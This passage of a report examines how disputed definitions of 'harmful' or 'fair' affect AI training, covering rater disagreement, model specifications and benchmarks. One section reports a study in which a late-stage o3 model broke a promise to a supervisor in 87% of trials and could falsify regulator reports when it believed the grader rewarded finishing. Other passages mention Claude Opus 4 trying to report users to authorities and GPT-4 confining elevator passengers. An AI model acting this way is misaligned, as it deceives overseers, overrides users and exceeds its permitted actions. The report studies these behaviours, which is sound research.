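The reliability formula from the start of this report shows the mildest form of the problem. Suppose true quality and rating errors are independent and normally distributed, and reliability is 0.6. The best-rated of 100 replies will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above average, of which 1.5 is real quality and 1.0 is rating error. The best-rated of 10,000 will score about 3.9, of which 2.3 is real quality. Selecting from more replies still improves quality, but the gap between the top reply's rating and its real quality grows.

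Errors that all lean the same way are more harmful than random ones. If raters slightly overvalue a confident tone, training can keep making replies more confident long after this stops helping anyone. When experts dispute the target, they also disagree about what counts as an error. A supporter of rule A would see any reward for following rule B as an error that training amplifies.

Optimisation can also turn a narrow majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's replies. The usual training objective balances high scores against staying close to the original model. Halpern and colleagues give its ideal solution, which multiplies the original probability of each reply by $e^{k u}$, where $u$ is the reply's score and $k$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the original model produces X and Y equally often, and 60% of raters prefer X. The Bradley-Terry scores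 then differ by $\log 1.5$, so the odds of X against Y become $1.5^k$.

| Strength of training ($k$) | Share of replies that are X |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

The model's replies happen to match the split among raters at $k = 1$, but at $k = 10$ they almost never express the view held by 40% of raters, even though the reward model recorded the split correctly.

### Learning what the grader rewards

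A model may also learn to do whatever its grader rewards. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves the same as one that does what they intend. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred one thing and users or developers preferred the opposite. They trained a second set of copies on documents with the preferences swapped. The more a model's behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking they judged it to be.

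They applied this to four stages of a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, without any safety training. They first tested coding-style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later stages followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones did. When the documents instead set users against the company's leadership, the results changed comparatively little across stages, so a better ability to learn from documents does not alone explain the coding result.

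The researchers then tested the model's honesty by requiring it to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the late model's rate before it read any of the documents. Reading that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, even though the same documents said OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

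These findings are experimental and lack the generality of the theorems about voting. They come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the increase was smaller and sometimes uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks. The method also had trouble with one of three models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please a known party. It rated the model trained to please users as slightly favouring the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

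If this tendency extends to graders who define a concept differently, which Højmark and colleagues did not study, a model could apply whichever definition its current grader seems to hold. It would include a disclaimer when tested by psychiatrists who insist on one and omit it for those who don't. Both groups could then approve the model without learning how it answers users when nobody is grading.

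## Can a written specification settle what a model should aim at?

A developer can try to stop a model from following each grader's private standard by writing down one standard and grading every reply against it. OpenAI trains its models using a public Model Spec that describes how they should behave, and Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution. Medicare's SEP-1 rule didn't end the dispute over sepsis, but a company can retrain its model, which Medicare can't do with doctors.

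### Firm rules and defaults

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Neither users nor the developers who build products on the model can override the top two levels, called root and system. The lower levels are mostly defaults. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts a guideline against swearing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) contrasts a user who asks the model to roast them, which it should generally do, with one who wants help making a bomb, which it should refuse. Under the 2025 text, the model should "default to inaction" if two root-level principles conflict.

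OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Most rules are still defaults, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and finds the order of authority essentially unchanged. One difference is that the rule on controlling side effects moved from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it.

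The Spec is clearest about extreme harms. Its red lines, which Mowshowitz also found unchanged, forbid using the models to "facilitate critical and high severity harms", such as genocide, biological weapons and mass surveillance. It is much less specific about other harms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises harm minimisation as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. That leaves open which consequences count as harms. The psychiatrist who worried about cold answers and the one who mostly passed anything safe could both accept OpenAI's wording.

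Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, relies more on explanation. It replaced a list of standalone principles with reasons why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. The two approaches overlap, since OpenAI also gives reasons.

OpenAI's levels of authority often determine who decides but leave open what is right. One hospital could tell a GPT-based tool to apply SEP-1 and another Sepsis-3, without OpenAI having to choose between them. Deferring to an instruction is harder when the person giving it is not the one who might suffer from it.

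### 300,000 conflicts between values

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where a specification gives conflicting or insufficient guidance. They began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, three language models wrote a user request that made it hard to satisfy both values. The models also wrote versions in which the user clearly leaned towards one value. In one example, a user has to address a company's board in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%.

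The researchers collected answers from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored, from 0 to 6, how far each answer favoured or opposed each value. Of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 220,000 (roughly 73%) produced a significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 (roughly 23%) divided most of them. These shares are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to cause conflict. Models from different companies also have different written instructions, so they can disagree even if no company's instructions are flawed.

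A better test used only five OpenAI models, which all had the same Spec. Three models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied with the Spec, and an answer that the majority found ambiguous counted as a failure. One of the judges, o3, was also among the five models being tested.

| Answers from the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | Scenarios that divided all twelve models | Scenarios that divided the OpenAI models |
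|---|---|---|---|
| All complied | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some complied | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| None complied | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues treat the bottom row as a sign of problems in the Spec itself, and some of their examples support this. Under the Spec, models were supposed to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid giving dangerous information, so answering some research questions would break the second principle and refusing would break the first. But five models from one company may also share a failing from their training. Even in the last column, at least one answer complied in about 95% of scenarios, so outright contradictions seem to be much rarer than disagreement.

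The top row shows a different problem. In 17.9% of the scenarios that divided OpenAI's models, every answer complied with the Spec even though the answers differed greatly. For instance, all five models refused to explain how to build a firearm from household items, but only some suggested other ways for the user to stay safe. The Spec allowed both kinds of answer, so a developer who trained only for compliance would have no reason to prefer the more useful one.

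### Judges with the same text

The three judges also disagreed about what the Spec required. Over 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. Since they flagged about 40% of answers on average, they would agree about 52% of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two judges, was 0.42.

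Claude's greater strictness caused some of that disagreement, but Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreements they examined came from different readings of the Spec. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. The answer listed many other topics and contained no false statements. o3 accepted this answer, but Claude judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the requirement of factual accuracy.

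In another case, a user asked how banks assess loan applications. This time o3 was stricter and objected that the answer didn't say it wasn't from a licensed financial professional, while Claude accepted it as an educational example. The psychiatrists had split over a similar disclaimer with only a short rating scale to guide them, but the judges disagreed even with the complete Spec.

These results come from 2025 models and a 2025 version of the Spec, so they don't measure how well the reorganised text works. They also leave out human readers, who might agree more or less than the models did.

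### Borrowing from the law

Courts have long had to apply general words to cases that nobody foresaw. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers have adopted written rules like those in law, but not the institutions that keep their interpretation consistent. The paper focuses on constitutional AI, a training method in which a model uses written principles to criticise and compare answers, and is then trained on those judgments. Under a principle such as "minimize harm", the judging model might count only physical injury in one case and include damage to someone's reputation in the next, which would make the training data inconsistent.

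In one example, GPT-4 controlled an elevator and was instructed to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A passenger told the model that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. A couple then got in, apparently unaware of this, and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in for their safety. When told later that some time had passed, it let them out because confinement might now do more harm than good. The model had weighed the harms differently under the same law.

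Legal systems limit this freedom. Agencies turn vague statutes into detailed regulations, and courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague to guide anyone. Judges follow earlier rulings and use canons, which are standard rules for reading legal texts. He and colleagues adapted two of these methods. They revised ambiguous rules to reduce disagreement among a panel of model judges, and gave the judges instructions on how to interpret rules. Each method made judgments significantly more consistent on 5,000 scenarios taken from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

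Greater consistency makes judgments more reliable, but not necessarily more valid. If a developer defined harm as physical injury only, judges would probably agree more often, but they would also agree that ruining someone's reputation with a false story was harmless. A procedure that rewards agreement could favour such a definition unless someone checks what the revision left out.

He and colleagues also point out that vague wording can help people agree to pass a law, because each of them can expect it to be interpreted the way they prefer. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that its staff could often reach real consensus once they wrote the trade-offs down precisely. But those staff all work for the same company, and outsiders may object to the same precise wording.

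OpenAI compares its method to a constitution with case law, and the Spec's worked examples serve partly as precedents. They help most when they cover cases that reasonable readers would decide differently. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they give little guidance on hard cases.

### What does "harmful refusal" measure?

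A specification also needs tests, and a test can combine several behaviours under one name. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined whether data from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard of language model scores, support the idea of a single trait, which the paper calls "harmful refusal", meaning a model's tendency to refuse dangerous or forbidden requests. Four of the leaderboard's datasets might measure such a trait. On three, models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average, which left too little variation to study. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%.

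The analysis covered 81 models and 398 HarmBench requests. Of the requests, 199 asked directly for something harmful, 99 put the request inside a longer scenario, and 100 asked for copyrighted text. Two language models graded the answers, and an answer passed only if both gave it a perfect score.

The first test used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its basic form, the probability that a model passes a request is

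$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability to refuse, $b$ is the difficulty of the request and $a$ is how sharply the request separates strong models from weak ones. If harmful refusal is one trait, a single $\theta$ for each model should predict its results about as well as several would. The researchers hid a fifth of the results and compared predictions by log loss, the penalty described in the previous section. The best version with one ability scored 0.322. A version with separate abilities for direct, contextual and copyright requests scored 0.258, and one with seven abilities, for different kinds of harm, scored 0.255. Going from one ability to three raises the typical probability given to the actual result from about 72% to 77%.

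Copyright accounts for much of the difference. Models' abilities on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but their abilities on copyright requests correlated with those two at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so a model could raise its score considerably by no longer reciting song lyrics, even if it refused no more requests about weapons than before.

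When the researchers removed the copyright requests, a model with two abilities still predicted better than a model with one, but only slightly (a loss of 0.278 against 0.293). This result is less secure than the first because the one-ability model may have been poorly fitted. On the full data, the same type of model had a loss of 0.470, although a simpler version that it includes as a special case had a loss of 0.330. Poor fitting could explain some of the small gap, so direct and contextual requests may measure nearly the same thing.

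The second test compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. If one trait explains the results, two models with equal ability should have the same chance of passing any given request, whoever made them. When the researchers matched models for ability using a single overall score, they found 13 requests on which the two companies' models differed in the main check and 17 in a second check. When they scored the three types of request separately, the counts fell to 1 and 2. Combining unlike behaviours in one score may have created most of the apparent differences between the companies. But the separate scores come from the same requests being checked, so they could also have hidden real differences.

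The two tests show that a developer who writes "refuse harmful requests" and then checks one score can't tell which part of the instruction the model has learned. Neither measures whether people disagree about harm. Even if everyone accepted HarmBench's list of harmful requests, its score would still mix memorisation with refusal.

A review cited by Branford and Kraft found that many test designers don't reach an agreed definition. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of 210 safety benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those 36 gave a principled reason for the levels.

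Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, they report exposure rates of about 1.15% for violence and extremism and 0.12% for sexual content. Those two figures seem to come from swapping the categories' frequencies. With the inputs that the researchers list, the formula gives

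$$(1-0.806)\times 0.79\% \approx 0.15\%, \qquad (1-0.848)\times 5.93\% \approx 0.90\%,$$

so sexual content comes out as the more frequent problem. Their broader point survives, since categories with similar refusal rates can still differ greatly in how often users would see a harmful reply. But the formula treats a sexual story and a plan for an attack as equally bad, and a developer would still have to decide how many of one are as serious as one of the other.

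### Rules or reasons

OpenAI argues that explicit rules let people predict a model's behaviour and tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the public would have nothing specific to debate, and the model would decide where the limits are. A smarter model wouldn't solve this, the company argues, because "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics. OpenAI wants its rules to be clear enough that one reader can write a reply and another can recognise it as clearly following or breaking them. Agreement at a kappa of 0.42 falls well short of that, at least for model judges and deliberately difficult requests.

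Rules also fail in situations their writers didn't expect. Adding a rule for each one makes the text longer and conflicts between rules more likely. The reason behind a rule can cover cases that no list mentions. For example, a model that has learned that disclaimers exist to stop people from relying on it too much could work out when a voice assistant for children needs one, even if the text discusses only written chats.

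A written principle can also lead to behaviour its writers never intended. An early list of principles for constitutional AI included choosing the answer "less risky for humanity in the long run". He and colleagues think this principle could justify harming individual users. They mention that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried in tests to report users to the authorities for seriously immoral conduct, though Anthropic had not explicitly told it to. They acknowledge that nobody has traced this behaviour to a vague principle.

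The reorganised Spec tries to limit such freedom. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. GPT should point out consequences the user may have overlooked, such as regret over an angry email, and leave the decision to the user. This is a sensible way to handle doubt about one person's wishes, but it helps less when the user and the email's recipient want different things.

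To compare the two approaches directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on bare rules and another on the same rules with explanations, then test both on situations that neither text mentions. People who had read the texts could predict each model's answers beforehand, and the difference in their accuracy would measure how much less predictable the explanations made the model.

### Three ways to write one rule

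A written specification can end a dispute that continues only because nobody has made a choice, or because graders don't know what the developer chose. The psychiatrists' disagreement over whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI is partly this kind of dispute, and a developer could respond with any of three rules.

The simplest rule would require the reminder in every reply to a user who mentions suicide. Graders would rarely disagree about whether a reply complied, and the model could learn the rule easily. Even with better grading, the psychiatrist who thought a referral was enough would still consider some of the reminders pointless.

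A softer rule might require the reminder "when the user may be relying on the chatbot as they would on a professional". All three psychiatrists could probably accept this wording, but they would then disagree about individual users, partly because they know too little about each one and partly because they differ on how much reliance is too much. More details about each user would reduce only the disagreement caused by missing information.

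The developer could also let each clinic that uses the chatbot decide. Every clinic would get consistent replies, and its staff, rather than the developer, would have the argument. But many people talk to chatbots without going through a clinic, and the developer would still have to choose what the model tells them.

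## How far does a disputed value resemble a disputed diagnosis?

A developer deciding what a chatbot should tell a suicidal user resembles a hospital choosing a sepsis definition, because both have several workable definitions to choose from. Medicare and the CDC define sepsis for different purposes. Similarly, a company's lawyers may want "harmful" to cover anything that could lead to a lawsuit, while a psychiatrist wants it to cover a reply that leaves a frightened person with nobody to talk to.

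Definitions also change after developers have trained models on them. The organ-failure score behind Sepsis-3 changed in October 2025, three years after Epic released an alert based on the old version. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec a year later, and any replies people had graded against the earlier text kept their old labels.

The same case can get opposite labels under different definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that AI systems are already "artificial general intelligence" because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It tested the claim against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Three other families did not, and the fifth, which asks whether AI can replace human workers, needed evidence that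 the claim didn't supply.

These similarities would hold for almost any word that people define in several ways, so they don't yet show that a lesson from medicine applies to values.

### Checking a definition against outcomes

Suppose someone defined sepsis as an infection in a patient born in March. Those patients would die no more often than other infected patients and would benefit no more from prompt treatment, so doctors would have good reason to drop the definition. Deaths are better at ruling out bad definitions than at choosing between good ones, as the two versions of SOFA showed. Response to treatment can reveal more. Researchers could take patients who meet one definition but not another and randomly assign some of them to early antibiotics. If the antibiotics helped, doctors would have a reason to treat such patients, whatever the label. (Organ failure is a weaker check on Sepsis-3,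 because the definition already requires it.)

People disagree about whether values have any such check. The philosopher David Hume observed that facts alone never entail what anyone ought to do. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that records of human choices therefore can't settle what an AI system should value, since the same choice may reflect a deep commitment or a misreading.

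But Hume's observation applies to medicine too. The fact that a patient will die without antibiotics does not entail that a doctor should prescribe them. Doctors add the premise that the death would be bad. Researchers can test sepsis definitions against outcomes because hardly anyone disputes that premise.

People also agree on some premises about chatbots. Nearly everyone would call a reply harmful if it led a user to attempt suicide. A trial could compare a chatbot that keeps reminding users it is an AI with one that doesn't, and record how many users of each seek help and how many stop using it. If the reminders drove people away and protected nobody, the psychiatrist who insisted on them might reconsider.

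No such trial would settle the case of the parent who wanted a science course without evolution. Two people could follow the child for twenty years, agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether the omission did harm. Moral realists, who believe there are facts about right and wrong, can say one of the two is mistaken. Other philosophers deny that such facts exist. Even if the realists are right, they have no agreed way to test moral claims, whereas researchers can test definitions of sepsis by counting deaths.

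Judging by outcomes can also mislead. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If Transformers later caused severe harm, a test based only on consequences would classify the system as misaligned, even though nobody could have foreseen the harm in 2000. Negligence law avoids this problem by judging an action on what people could have known beforehand. A label of "harmful" needs a similar rule about whose knowledge counts and at what time.

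### How thermometers improved without a standard

Physicists once had to improve their measurement of temperature without a true value to compare it with. As the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), reading temperature $T$ from the height $h$ of a liquid in a tube requires knowing the relation $T = f(h)$, but one can't find $f$ by experiment without already knowing the temperature.

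*Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes, reproduces Chang's figures for thermometers each filled with one of three liquids. The thermometers agree at the two fixed points, 0 and 100, but not in between.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

An operationalist would say that each type of thermometer defines its own standard of temperature. A conventionalist would choose one type as the standard, perhaps the one that made the laws of physics simplest. A realist would say that at most one can be correct. Medicare and the CDC act like operationalists about sepsis, since each computes its own quantity for its own use.

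In the 1840s the French scientist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing the true temperature, by checking whether those of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass diverged at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better, so he preferred air. Chang calls the wider pattern epistemic iteration, which The HPS Podcast summarises as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched sensations of hot and cold, and then used them to correct those sensations. For example, a cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature barely changes.

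A developer could treat "harmful" in the same way, by training on rough labels, studying the cases where the model and careful raters disagree, and rewriting the definition. Regnault's check would help too. If psychiatrists reverse a third of their own labels a month later, they need a better rating scale, whatever harm turns out to be. *Heating up the measurement debate* (Bringmann and Eronen, 2016) draws on the same history to discuss validity in psychology.

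The main objection is that thermometer makers had reason to expect agreement, because laws of nature connect temperature with pressure, volume and energy. Better instruments therefore tended to converge. Nothing guarantees that definitions of harm will do the same. Two groups could each make their own definition perfectly consistent and end up further apart than they began. Sepsis is between these cases. The SOFA score predicts deaths in intensive care better than the old signs of inflammation do, yet after more than thirty years of revision, doctors and agencies use more definitions of sepsis than they did in 1991.

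### Does harmfulness cause the rating?

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. By this definition, consistent results and accurate predictions are not enough to make a test valid. For example, children with bigger feet tend to read better because both come with age, but shoe size is not a valid reading test because reading ability doesn't make feet grow.

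By this standard, SOFA could be a valid measure of sepsis if infected patients share a harmful bodily response that damages their organs and so raises their scores. But nobody yet knows whether they do, or whether doctors use "sepsis" for several unrelated processes, in which case there would be no single attribute for the score to measure.

How closely a disputed rating of "harmful" resembles a disputed diagnosis depends on what the developer says the rating measures. Psychiatrists' disapproval exists and causes their ratings, so the ratings can be a valid measure of disapproval. The risk that a reply will lead someone to attempt suicide also exists, but the ratings measure it only if psychiatrists can detect it in the text. Harmfulness independent of anyone's chosen definition may not exist. A developer who trains on these ratings can defend the claim "this model predicts what our psychiatrists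 would object to" much more easily than "this model detects harm".

The view of Borsboom and colleagues would exclude some useful measures. A rise in income raises a person's socioeconomic status, not the reverse, yet a government may still find an index of status helpful when it decides where to spend money. A fairness score computed from error rates is similar. Defenders can reasonably reply that an index can be useful without being a measurement. But someone must then judge the index by its usefulness, and people with different purposes will judge it differently.

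### Disputes that evidence can't end

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) describes an invented sport, something like skittles, in which teams compete to be "the champions". There are no points and no judges. One team specialises in speed, another in direction, another in spin, and each team's supporters sincerely believe that theirs plays the game best. The supporters all admire the same original team but disagree about what made it great. Gallie thinks that words such as "art", "democracy" and "social justice" work like "the champions". People argue endlessly about how to use them and support their positions with respectable evidence.

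W. B. Gallie sets seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. They fit the fairness of a risk score such as COMPAS reasonably well, and they fit sepsis better than one might expect.

| Gallie's condition | Fairness of a risk score | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| The word credits someone with a valued achievement | Yes | No, it names an illness |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, such as error rates and accuracy | Infection, organ failure and a link between them |
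| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes | Yes |
| It can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict | Yes | Yes, as treatments change |
| Each side knows that others contest its use | Yes | Yes |
| All sides accept the authority of an original example | Perhaps equality before the law | Perhaps the textbook case |
| Competition between the uses plausibly helps to develop what the example achieved | Possibly | Possibly |

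Gallie suspected that no purely descriptive concept would be at once complex, open to rival rankings of its parts, and unpredictable in its development. Sepsis seems to be all three, so either he was wrong or the word "sepsis" also expresses a judgment about who needs urgent care. "Harmful" fits his account of contested concepts less neatly than "fair" or "safe" because it condemns instead of praising.

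If "fair" is essentially contested, a developer shouldn't expect further evidence to settle the dispute over its meaning the way it usually settles disputes between scientific theories. Gallie thinks evidence can still give people good reason to change their minds. In his analogy of competing teams, a strong performance by one team can give a wavering supporter of another a good reason to switch, even if it leaves committed supporters unmoved. A rater who changes a label may likewise have been persuaded by a good argument. Gallie also thinks rival uses have "permanent potential critical value", which a developer loses by deleting the minority's labels.

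Gallie himself raises the strongest objection, that the two sides may be using one word for two things. Bowling fast and bowling straight could be different aims, in which case separate names would end the dispute. He answers that the rivals are all trying to continue the same original example. This answer works better for Christianity than for AI, where it is hard to name an example that everyone accepts. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether "artificial general intelligence" meets this condition.

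The COMPAS dispute would have continued even if the two sides had used different names for their standards of fairness. If the journalists had called theirs "equal error rates" and the company had called its own "equal meaning of a score", both sides could have agreed about every number. But a court that uses one score for everyone would still have to decide which property the score should have.

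### Agreeing on a procedure

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that developers need principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and that they can find these without identifying the true moral theory. He considered three ways to do so: looking for values that many traditions already share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society; and combining people's views through voting and similar methods.

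The psychiatrists' dispute over reminders shows how the second method might work. People would choose a policy without knowing whether they will be users who find the reminders cold and leave, or users who would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a therapist. They would want to know how common each kind of user is and how badly each could suffer. Even with those facts, they might disagree. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people in this position would protect whoever ends up worst off, which could favour reminders even if only a few users needed them. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest average benefit, which could favour leaving the reminders out.

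Großmann discusses a later version of the idea, in which Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values but objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. The objection is strongest when the target is fairness, because people who disagree about what is fair may disagree about the process for the same reasons. Voting doesn't avoid this, since the same 100 raters can choose different replies under different voting rules.

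Moving a dispute from the value itself to the process for settling it can still help. People who lose an election usually accept the result without deciding that the winner was right. But a respected process may not settle much when people outside it need the definition for something else. Medicare, for example, kept its own sepsis rule after a panel of specialists wrote the Sepsis-3 definition.

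### Targets that divide and move

A developer with an accepted process still needs a target that stays the same long enough to train on. Großmann, writing in November 2026, argues that human values provide no unique, static target. People disagree about what the target should be, developers struggle to find out what people want, and the target changes over time. Even narrow tasks involve value judgments. Researchers who tried to remove gender bias from a model's word associations had to decide which links were stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning. They cut the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female".

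Sepsis has all of these difficulties, and hospitals still run alerts that predict it far better than chance. Training can therefore be worthwhile without a single, fixed target, and Großmann accepts that people can build useful systems while objectives conflict. The argument is stronger against the idea that someone could solve alignment once and then stop.

Researchers also define "alignment" itself in competing ways. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, June 2026) distinguishes three aims that researchers call alignment: AI that reliably does what people ask, AI that doesn't worsen social problems such as discrimination, and AI that doesn't pursue goals of its own and escape human control. Progress on one aim can set back another. A chatbot that states fewer falsehoods spreads less misinformation, but a researcher worried about loss of control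 may object that it has also become more capable, unless extra safeguards come with the change. Evidence could partly resolve this conflict, because its seriousness depends on whether capable systems will hide their goals.

Some of the confusion has a simpler cause, which is that researchers don't always specify their target. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, had annotators read the titles and abstracts of 281 papers about making AI behave in socially desirable ways and label each paper's aim. The most common label was "underspecified", though the full papers may be clearer. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, suggests asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to get there. A hospital choosing a definition of sepsis has to ask much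 the same questions.

A concept's meanings can also diverge after training. In a paper first posted in December 2025, Spizzirri gives the example of consent. When developers train an assistant, "consent" may mean that the user explicitly approves an action. If the assistant later becomes a trusted companion, users may approve things that they would otherwise have refused. Explicit approval used to go together with a choice free of manipulation, but users can now give that approval when their choice has been manipulated. The meanings of "transparency" diverge in a similar way once a system can give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer.

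Courts have long set aside gifts and contracts that someone obtained by exploiting another person's trust, so this kind of manipulated consent, which Spizzirri presents as a new ethical category, will be familiar to lawyers. It seems right to claim only that the training labels didn't record the distinction, because none of the examples required it. In that case, developers could relabel the examples and retrain the model. Spizzirri objects to specifications that stop changing, and the paper allows for ones that keep responding to what happens.

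Frequent revision carries its own risk, because a model can influence the people who revise its target. Großmann calls this performative target shift. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users and they come to enjoy it. The next group of raters rewards flattery more, and the retrained model scores higher, although nobody is better off by their original standards.

A sepsis alert can also change its own labels, but a hospital can still check whether the alert helps by counting deaths among all its patients, because an alert can't change their view that dying is bad for them. An AI trained on values may change the standards of the people who would have to notice its influence.

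### Where the comparison holds

The lesson from sepsis applies to another disputed target to the extent that all sides accept some outcome as a test of that target.

| Disputed label | Outcomes that most people accept as relevant | What they could still dispute if they knew the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Death, lasting organ damage, benefit from treatment | How many people to treat unnecessarily to catch one more case |
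| Harmful reply to a suicidal user | Suicide attempts, whether the user gets help | How far to restrict what other users can discuss |
| Fair risk score | New offences, errors in each group | Which rates should be equal |

The dispute over which replies to suicidal users are "harmful" is fairly similar to the dispute over how to define sepsis. Good studies could rule out some definitions of "harmful", and the remaining dispute would be about trade-offs like those hospitals make when they set the threshold for an alert. The dispute over fairness is much less similar, because better records of who reoffended would not have settled the COMPAS dispute.

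Medical questions and value questions don't divide neatly into those that can be tested against outcomes and those that can't, and a single word can cover both kinds. "Harmful" can describe a wrong drug dose, which doctors can check against what happens to patients, or a science course that omits evolution, which may have no comparable test. A reward model that gives each reply one score for harm treats both as the same kind of error.

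## What can developers do when the target stays disputed?

Developers rarely have time to wait until experts agree on a definition. They can choose one definition, test a system against several, try to reduce the disagreement, keep the disagreement in the training data, pass it on to users, or build a system that asks when it is unsure. They can combine most of these approaches, but different approaches can lead to opposite replies to the same message.

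### Choosing one definition and publishing it

The simplest response is to pick a definition, state its purpose and publish it. A hospital might announce that its alert predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3 because the hospital wants early warning of organ failure, and that nobody should use the alert to compare hospitals. Publishing a definition gives critics something specific to object to, as OpenAI argues of its Model Spec, though it doesn't make the definition right.

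Researchers often skip this step. Dönmez and Falenska's annotators often couldn't find a clear target in papers' abstracts. When the two researchers read some of the papers more closely, they found that many didn't define whose judgments counted and few gave a theoretical reason for their choices.

A model can favour one side of a dispute even if its developer never chose one. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, had experts rate 48 principles for AI in teaching, then repeatedly asked GPT-5.1 to choose between pairs of scenarios based on them. The model's preferences largely matched the experts' where the experts agreed, but diverged where they were split. For example, the experts disagreed on how far AI should respond to learners' emotions, and GPT-5.1 favoured responding to them. The prompt allowed only two answers, so the model couldn't abstain. But its choices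 formed a consistent order in 99.8% of the sampled sets of three scenarios, compared with about 75% for choices made by coin toss.

Publishing a single definition can make the dispute look settled. To avoid this, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose in *Living constitutions* that countries building their own language models mark each provision of a model's constitution as settled, contested, or underdetermined (deliberately left for later interpretation). A contested provision would include the minority's wording, with the same standing as the main text and a note of who proposed it and why. The same committee would draft both versions so that the minority's isn't worse written.

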